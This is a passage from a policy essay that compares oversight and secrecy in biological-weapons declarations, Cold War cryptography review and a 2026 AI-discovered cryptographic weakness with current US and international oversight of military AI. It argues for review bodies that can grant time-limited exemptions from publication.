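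New START expired in February 2026 despite its good measurements. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. A publication requirement for military AI would depend on the same political willingness, with much poorer tools for checking compliance. In that respect, it would be more like the yearly declarations that countries make about biological research, which no international inspectorate verifies.

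## The record in biological defence and cryptography

Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons (United Nations, 2025). They may still do defensive research, for example on vaccines and detectors. A laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax, so a visitor may be unable to tell its work from the early stages of a weapon. The convention has no inspectors to look into doubtful cases, so members rely mainly on what they tell one another.

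### The yearly declarations

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the exchange. Diplomats call the returns confidence-building measures. Governments are politically but not legally obliged to send them by 15 April, because later conferences created them and the treaty does not mention them.

One of the forms covers national research programmes on biological defence. A government with such a programme reports the programme's aims, main lines of research, total funding and the share that goes to contractors. For each main laboratory, it gives the location, the floor area at each level of biological containment, the number of military and civilian staff, and the microbes they study. It also describes the laboratory's policy on publishing and lists its papers from the past twelve months. This is probably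 the closest thing in arms control to a regular publication duty for defence research.

On another form, governments only have to describe how they encourage scientists to publish. The members have agreed that basic biological research related to the treaty should generally be unclassified, and they want the same for applied research as far as national and commercial interests allow. But no outsider reviews a decision to keep a result secret, and a ministry could cite "national interests" to hide almost anything.

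The share of members sending a return each year has grown slowly, from less than a third in the early 2000s to a little over 40% around 2010 and more than half in the early 2020s. A missing return is poor evidence of cheating, because many of the countries that do not send one have no defence programme to report and few officials to fill in forms. The treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, publishes a return only if the country agrees, according to its *CBM Report Submissions* page. Most countries have not agreed, so roughly one member in five reports publicly.

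The secretariat passes the returns on without checking them. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, calls the returns promising but lists several weaknesses, including doubts about their accuracy and too few people analysing them. Members have been discussing improvements in a working group, whose chairman circulated a draft text in July 2025. Progress is slow. According to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, the members' annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions.

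Governments reveal little by listing their laboratories and the papers they have already published, yet more than thirty years passed before half the members did so in the same year. A duty to publish new AI methods would require them to reveal far more. The returns are still useful, because other governments can compare them with satellite images, scientific journals and the accounts of people who have worked in the laboratories.

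### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medical products. Some of its institutes did make these products, while others developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons for the armed forces. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who learned cover stories for their work and in many cases knew only their own part of it.

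Outsiders got their first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

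Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the organisation after he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders privately in 1990, and Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them and denied that there was a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave American officials a fuller account after he emigrated that year. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

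The Soviet Union's yearly declarations from 1987 to 1991 did not admit to any offensive work, and Russia reported the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it. A government willing to break a treaty will also file false declarations. Biopreparat's civilian disguise would suit an AI laboratory even better, because a team could publish good papers on logistics or medical imaging while keeping its weapons work out of its reports. An oversight body would need sources inside the laboratory to discover this.

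An oversight body that relies on whistleblowers might wait a long time for one. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had a very large staff and still kept its purpose largely hidden for about fifteen years. A whistleblower would probably come forward sooner in a democracy, because Soviet citizens who talked risked severe punishment. But an AI laboratory may have fewer than a hundred employees, and so fewer potential whistleblowers. The British and American governments also kept what the Biopreparat defector Vladimir Pasechnik told them from the public for some time, partly to protect their relations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. An international body that learned of a breach could come under similar pressure to deal with it privately.

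### The failed protocol and the 2001 disclosures

The Soviet case strengthened the argument for inspections. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory, including for defence laboratories. A new organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated a suspected violation if a member asked. By 2001, the chairman had a draft of more than 200 pages.

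The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol's site visits would probably not catch a determined cheat, but would expose defence secrets and the commercial secrets of drug companies. Other governments did not want an agreement without the United States, and the talks collapsed. At a conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

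On 4 September, six weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* described several secret US defence projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. It had used the factory to make a harmless bacterium. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified in a way that could defeat a vaccine. The United States had not reported these projects in its yearly returns.

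The American government said that the work was all defensive. That may well be true, but its own officials had disagreed about whether the treaty permitted the bomblet. Foreign governments could not tell whether the work was defensive, and Washington would surely have been alarmed to find another country testing germ bomblets in secret. Full returns would have let the United States explain the projects before reporters did. According to the newspaper's sources, the wish to keep such projects secret was also an important reason for rejecting the protocol. If so, the projects are another example of Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff.

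The anthrax project began after Russian scientists described their modified strain in a journal in 1997 and American officials wanted to know whether their own vaccine would work against it. The publication gave the United States an early warning, but it also gave an intelligence agency a reason to make more of a dangerous organism. A ministry could similarly copy a published AI method to test its defences, then claim that its copy was too sensitive to declare.

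The returns are exchanged between governments, and the officials who decide what counts as reportable answer to the government that commissioned the work, so American legislators were not well placed to catch the omissions. The 2001 case therefore gives some support to the idea of an outside body that reviews secrets. Such a body could have read the file on the bomblet and asked why it was missing from the return, without publishing the design.

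### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. University researchers then began to make important discoveries, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The NSA first tried to use existing laws. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes private inventors who applied for a patent and received an order to keep their invention secret. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible, but government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible for the order. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science* in 1978, and the government lifted the order that autumn.

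The NSA also took an interest in research grants. In the summer of 1980, its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the National Science Foundation about proposals by two leading cryptographers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that the two men approach it about funding. The mathematician Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the moment with the arrival of government controls in nuclear physics and genetic research.

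In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send the NSA their papers at about the time they sent them to a journal. If the agency thought a paper dangerous, it could ask the author to change it or not to publish. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only make recommendations, so the author could still publish. The one dissenter in the study group was George Davida, a computer scientist who had received a secrecy order on his own work in 1978.

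The agency reviewed a few dozen papers in the first years and seldom asked for changes. Few papers may have been dangerous, or researchers may not have submitted the dangerous ones. Nobody can say how much the system protected without knowing what the agency never saw.

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers faded mainly because the research spread beyond the people who had agreed to take part. Cryptographers in other countries had no reason to consult an American spy agency, and authors often sent their papers to colleagues long before journals printed them. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption methods. Xerox complied, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it online and was not prosecuted.

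Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 had also been voluntary, but the physicists who sent it their papers shared the government's fear of a German bomb. Many cryptographers in the 1980s thought that the public needed strong codes and suspected the NSA of wanting weak ones. Reviewers using the same procedure need much more power when authors don't share their aims. The NSA was also a poor choice of reviewer because it could use what it read to break codes. A defence ministry that reviewed outside AI research would have a similar interest in the results.

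### The secret discovery of public-key methods

The academics whose work alarmed the NSA were partly repeating discoveries a government had already made. Earlier codes required the sender and recipient to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the separate key needed to decrypt it.

A toy version of the best-known method, RSA, uses the prime numbers 3 and 11. Their product is 33, and the owner publishes 33 and the power 3. To send the number 4, someone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to a private power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and there is no publicly known way to split them with ordinary computers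 in a reasonable time.

Three employees of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, developed the main ideas in secret.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A method like RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

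GCHQ did not reveal its work on public-key cryptography until 1997. It had made little use of the methods at first because the computers of the time were slow, while the academics' version became the basis of security on the internet. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of two to six years that it hardly used, and officials kept the secret for about two decades after outsiders had discovered the same methods. An exemption from publication with an expiry date would have made officials justify the continued secrecy.

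IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. Agencies choose which old secrets to reveal, so the known cases may understate how far ahead of public research they have been. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the last American code-breaking successes the public knows in detail date from the Second World War.

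### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the US code-breaking agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

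A research group should not have to publish a result like this quickly. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a small correction to one program cannot repair them. Everyone who uses an affected algorithm has to replace it, and the two companies expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Under a duty to report every six months, a weakness found in the summer of 2026 would have become public by about the start of 2027. Criminals and foreign spies could then have begun work on an attack while banks and hospitals were still changing their systems.

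How much damage they could have done is uncertain. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A full description of the method might therefore have helped a rich government more than an ordinary thief.

Disclosing only that a weakness existed also caused trouble. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described the speculation that followed, including fears that much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Some people confused the secret findings with Anthropic's 30 November paper about a theoretical attack on newer algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to understand the warnings.

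Part of the secret also soon came out. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites. According to Soghoian, the programmer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods on the list and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA. Officials can hardly give useful advice about a weakness without hinting at where it is. The officials in this case might have done better to name the affected algorithms and withhold only the method of attack, though rivals would then have known exactly where to look.

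It is also unclear who made the decision to withhold, or on what authority. The companies chose to report their findings and presented withholding as their own policy, adopted in consultation with the government. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

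*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has denied wanting to slow AI. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial does not settle this, because the agency could ask for a pause in one field without wanting to slow AI in general.

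None of the possible legal bases fits well. The official statement of 2 December cites an executive order from June, but that order is about moving to new cryptography. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to the companies' promises in the White House Accord, which is voluntary. The government also uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it knows about. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

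VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and considered it smart and proactive. In its favour, the companies reported a serious danger early, and officials with the right skills acted on it before any known attack. But nobody outside could appeal, see the reasons or learn when the secrecy would end. The NSA also has the same conflict of interest as in the 1980s, with more at stake, because an agency that sees every new weakness first could use it against foreign targets before anyone repairs it. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a flaw secret.

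Secrecy may not delay others for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can too. One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a two-year exemption would far outlast the advantage it protected. A sensible exemption would end once most important systems had changed their algorithms, or earlier if someone else published the method.

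Critics worry more about restrictions on research than about the delay in publishing. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that researchers need to keep looking for weaknesses so that defenders can fix them. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, a protest by an academic cryptographer, warns that limits on AI tools would hinder the engineers who have to design replacements. Anthropic announced in December that it would block all customers from using its models to find new attacks on widely used cryptography. It expected this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that it might also block some legitimate mathematics. The percentage is a poor measure of the harm, since very few customers do this kind of research.

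The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities and companies in several countries, already advises on how to disclose a broken code and whom to tell. It has no power to see a secret finding or order its release. A similar group with that power, and with members who had no role in breaking foreign codes, could have told the public which precautions to take and set a date for reconsidering the secrecy. Some of the best candidates would be foreigners, who normally cannot get an American security clearance.

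## How existing oversight of military AI has worked

Legislative committees, auditors, inspectors general and senior defence officials already examine some secret military work. None of them decides what military researchers must publish, but their record shows how much a defence ministry tells its overseers and what happens when they object. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which publishes detailed rules for overseeing its armed forces.

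| American overseer | What it may see | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon officials under Directive 3000.09 | Plans and test results for certain autonomous weapons | Development or use of those weapons |
| Defence committees of Congress | Special access programmes, though sometimes only a few members learn the details | Any programme, if Congress refuses the money |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Covert action, though sometimes only eight leaders learn of it | Any operation, if Congress refuses the money |
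| The Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all defence records, unless the defence secretary blocks an inquiry | Nothing |
| Government Accountability Office | Most defence records | Nothing |

### The review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before troops can use it. They consider whether the weapon is lawful, whether it works in realistic conditions, and whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

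These officials can stop a weapon, but many military AI systems never go to them for review. Weapons that attack only the targets a person has selected are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in an urgent case. A model that recommends targets or plans a campaign does not count as an autonomous weapon, even if a busy commander accepts nearly all its advice.

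The directive's wording is another weakness. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points out that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate", or who would answer for an attack that broke the laws of war. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, more than a decade after the directive's first version.

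Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are strict, or whether they have ever refused anything, because there is no public record of their decisions. In late 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Congress later demanded yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, but those go to its defence committees. The Pentagon could probably publish the number of weapons approved and refused each year without revealing how any of them worked.

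### What Congress learns about secret programmes

American law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees at least 30 days before it starts a special access programme, and to report on existing programmes every year. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that, for the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive part of this duty by leaving some information out of the reports and sharing it only with each committee's chair, its senior member from the other party, its staff director and a designated security manager.

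A different law covers covert action, which it defines as activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees before an operation begins. Patell and Guest describe three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.
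- If the president gives no advance notice, Congress must hear of the operation "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and legislators have interpreted differently.
- After 180 days, the president can go on withholding the information from the full committees by telling the Gang of Eight that vital interests require it.

Patell and Guest conclude that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. The covert-action law would also leave out a lot of AI development even if presidents fully complied with it. An agency that trained a model in Virginia would not be influencing conditions abroad, so it might have nothing to report under this law until it planned to use the model in an operation.

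Congress can refuse to fund a programme. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal data, after news reports caused a public outcry. But a classified part of the same legislation let some of the tools continue to be used against foreign targets, and the work moved to an office linked to the NSA. Legislators approved this while most of the public thought the project had ended. The case suggests that public attention can force a decision that private briefings had not, and that secrecy can then limit the decision's effect.

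Legislators also receive more reports than they can study. According to Fortune (2026), the number that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, or nearly four a day. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI could draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. This could give officials more time to check the facts, but it could also make it easy to meet a new reporting requirement with text that nobody in the department has thought much about.

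The laboratory in the earlier examples, which wants to hide a training method for two years, would face few requirements under the American system. The method is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 would not apply. Under a 2009 executive order, an official with the authority to classify information would decide whether to keep the method secret. The order normally limits classification to ten years but allows 25. Congress might hear about the method if it were part of a special access programme, but the laboratory would not need approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

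The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments, can overrule some secrecy decisions. If someone asks the government to declassify a document and the agency refuses, the case can eventually go to the panel. The panel has released at least part of most of the documents it has considered, which suggests that agencies often keep more secret than other officials think necessary. This record is an encouraging precedent for a body that grants exemptions, but the panel usually deals with old documents, and someone first has to know enough to ask for them.

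### Lists that leave out the Pentagon

Most American government agencies have to list the ways they use AI, but the Defense Department is exempt, and the rules also leave out intelligence agencies and national security systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the number of uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

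A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told national security agencies to make yearly inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but did not require them to publish anything from them. Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, suggests the agencies could release unclassified summaries. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already publish some information about their AI systems, so she thinks more disclosure is possible than people commonly assume.

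The Pentagon counts its uses of AI for internal purposes and had recorded 378 by February 2026, but officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher. An oversight body would need a fuller list before it could decide which projects deserved an exemption, and it would have trouble detecting omissions if the ministry itself did not know which AI systems it was using.

### What the auditors found in October 2026

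On 14 October 2026 GAO published its review of how the Pentagon puts its AI principles into practice. A Senate committee had requested it in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes "Responsible AI" as the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which the department also expects to speed up adoption. A 2022 plan divides the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work.

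GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as recognising targets automatically. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question about the chosen use of AI | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
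| Has the organisation created oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 had |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

The answers suggest that creating a committee is easier than making sure somebody checks the system. They do not show how common these problems are. GAO warned that ten cases could not represent the whole department, and the organisations responsible for the systems supplied the answers. Most of the answers also predate the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which put more emphasis on speed, so the survey cannot show how that strategy has affected oversight.

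GAO's findings about staff and meetings are easier to interpret. By February 2026, the office's Responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished.

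The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the GAO report at length, the gap made it hard for the Joint Staff to coordinate tasks from the 2022 plan and for the Air Force to learn from other organisations while it was designing its own oversight. The council still has no charter that defines what it should do or how often it should meet.

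GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing problems. It also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations. The Pentagon agreed by email to both new recommendations. This agreement is a weak promise, because GAO found in 2023 that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and GAO's recommendations on that subject were still open in May 2026.

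The Pentagon's AI office has also lost some of its independence as an overseer. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. The under secretary therefore has a reason to treat slow safety work as an obstacle, even if the office's staff do not.

### Inspectors and weapons testers

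The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General can examine classified programmes and interview the people who run them. In November 2024 it reported that the Pentagon's AI office was behind schedule on some of its work, and released a redacted version of the evaluation. Its redacted release is a useful precedent for publishing criticism of military AI without exposing technical secrets.

An inspector general can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security but must tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including Robert Storch, who had announced the 2024 evaluation. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

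A separate office oversees the testing of weapons before troops depend on them. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered large cuts to its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that some remaining staff had to take on more programmes or unfamiliar types of weapon. The Government Accountability Office warned that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". Military AI probably needs more testing than older equipment because its failures can be hard to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that has learned to recognise vehicles in a forest but misidentifies them in a desert.

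The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence has published a report on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers, the officials who oversee AI safety and ethics in its branches. The report shows outsiders who is responsible, which is more than many ministries disclose. But the ministry is describing its own performance, so the report is less informative than an independent audit would be.

### Deeks's double black box

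Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government decisions much harder to check, a problem she calls the "double black box". The public cannot see classified work, so it depends on legislators, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers to oversee it. An AI model adds a second black box because even the officials who use it may not know why it recommended one course of action over another. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she writes that this makes it harder to tell whether a decision was legal and sensible, and who was to blame if it was not.

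Some of the difficulties are practical. A government lawyer who has to approve an operation may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train the model. A legislator may not realise that analysts relied on an AI tool for an important intelligence report, so nobody asks about its error rate. The GAO review supports this point. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said tools for Responsible AI were unavailable in its classified environment, and that the Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

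Deeks worries that people working in secret become careless or start to think alike, though she does not think officials generally act in bad faith. She believes outsiders would correct some of their mistakes. Her argument resembles Bostrom's case for outside scrutiny of AI safety, but she relies mainly on people with security clearance rather than on publication.

Her main remedy is a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert-action statute. It would restrict some uses, require reports to Congress, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a process for several departments to review risky systems before use. The military would have to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it keeps this use lawful. An expert board with access to secrets could examine what the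 military does not make public.

Patel supports much of this but doubts that the notification rules would transfer easily. A president can tell Congress about a covert operation because it is a single event. A model that helps run a battlefield may operate all day and make thousands of recommendations, so a law would need to specify which ones to report. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the information. Public explanations might be boilerplate, and she is not optimistic, given the agencies' preference for secrecy.

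The secret court that supervises some American surveillance is a more hopeful example. Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and the redacted versions have helped the public understand how certain programmes work and whether agencies follow the rules. A body that ruled on exemptions for military AI could publish its decisions in the same way, so that people would know roughly what it allowed and why, even if they could not see the methods.

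The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the existing board closest to Deeks's proposal. It can examine classified counterterrorism programmes, and it has reported on the use of facial recognition at airports. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few for the board to begin new work. A board that investigates the executive branch needs members whom the president cannot easily dismiss.

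Deeks also hopes technology companies can restrain the government. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Other contractors took over, and Maven is now one of the Pentagon's best-known AI systems. In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic wanted to restrict some military and surveillance uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk, and in May it made agreements with eight other companies to put AI on its classified networks. These cases suggest that a supplier can refuse to take part in a project but has little power to stop it if others will do the work.

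### Why officials keep military AI secret

Some reasons for secrecy are strong. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test in which engineers trained a system to detect people by having Marines walk around it for six days. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The Marines had seen how the system was trained, so they could guess what would confuse it. An enemy who read a full report on a targeting model's training data could work out how to evade it in the same way.

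Training data can also expose a country's sensors and intelligence sources, and even a new oversight rule can reveal information. Patell and Guest note that if the Pentagon suddenly announced special procedures for weapons developed by AI, rivals might conclude that it was close to having such weapons and speed up their own work.

These arguments are much weaker for other information. An enemy gains little from learning that seven posts in a safety office are empty, or that nobody has decided whether to monitor a system. In a memo quoted in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the Pentagon itself blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission. The department is testing whether AI can handle some of these decisions. Faster reviews could release more documents, but a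 model that learned from past decisions would probably copy the officials' excessive caution.

Secrecy also harms research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that universities doing military work will have to limit what they publish and which foreigners they work with. Governments may also restrict civilian methods too broadly because they are so useful to armed forces, particularly when officials are unsure which ones have military value.

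### Showing rivals that a state is holding back

Oversight at home could also reassure foreign governments. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if the United States seemed likely to develop AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. A frightened rival might attack first. To make this less likely, the United States could try to prove that it would hold back even if it gained such an advantage. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" but are unsure whether so large an advantage is possible.

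A promise alone would not be very convincing, because a government planning to attack would make the same promise. A costly signal may be more believable, depending on who bears the loss and when. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 by exploiting the advantage. If it had to spend 5 to seem peaceful, it would do so, wait until it was powerful, and then attack, so the spending would not be evidence of peaceful intent. But if it had deposited something worth 60 that it would lose by attacking, it would do better to hold back.

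Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with such a deposit. The advantage might be worth 500, which would make a deposit of 60 trivial. The government's intentions could also change, because new leaders take over or because power tempts the current ones. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once.

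Patell and Guest also propose that the Pentagon ban waivers for special access programmes on weapons developed with AI, so that more legislators would know about these programmes. Congress could also set a firm deadline for being told about covert action and require the president to consult it before using force. Such a law would need careful drafting, because one proposed definition of a significant armed conflict covers combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which might exclude a quick strike by autonomous weapons.

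Foreign governments cannot attend classified briefings, so these changes would reassure them only if they believed that American legislators would object to an attack. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. A rival would also want to know that the United States had no undisclosed powerful AI systems, which might require intrusive checks on American computing. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint difficult to prove to a rival that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure and needs only a little reassurance.

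In the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its duties include proposing safeguards against the misuse of advanced AI. Because the committee is part of the Pentagon, it is better suited to shaping policy than to investigating violations.

### Laws and declarations

International rules add little to this national oversight. The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, but a military system used for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily, has to comply with it. A company that sells the same product to an army and a hospital must follow the Act's rules for the hospital's version.

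The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The exclusions made the treaty easier for governments to accept, but they leave out the AI development that outsiders find hardest to observe.

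States have made several non-binding declarations about military AI. Support for them among the leading military powers has declined.

| Declaration | Supporters | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | China and Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China and Russia |
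| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States, China and Russia |

The A Coruña declaration encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI when this is consistent with national security, so even governments that support it can decide they have nothing to share. The yearly declarations on biological research at least give governments a standard form and a deadline. On a similar form for military AI, governments could state which office reviews new systems, how many people work there and how many systems they have examined.

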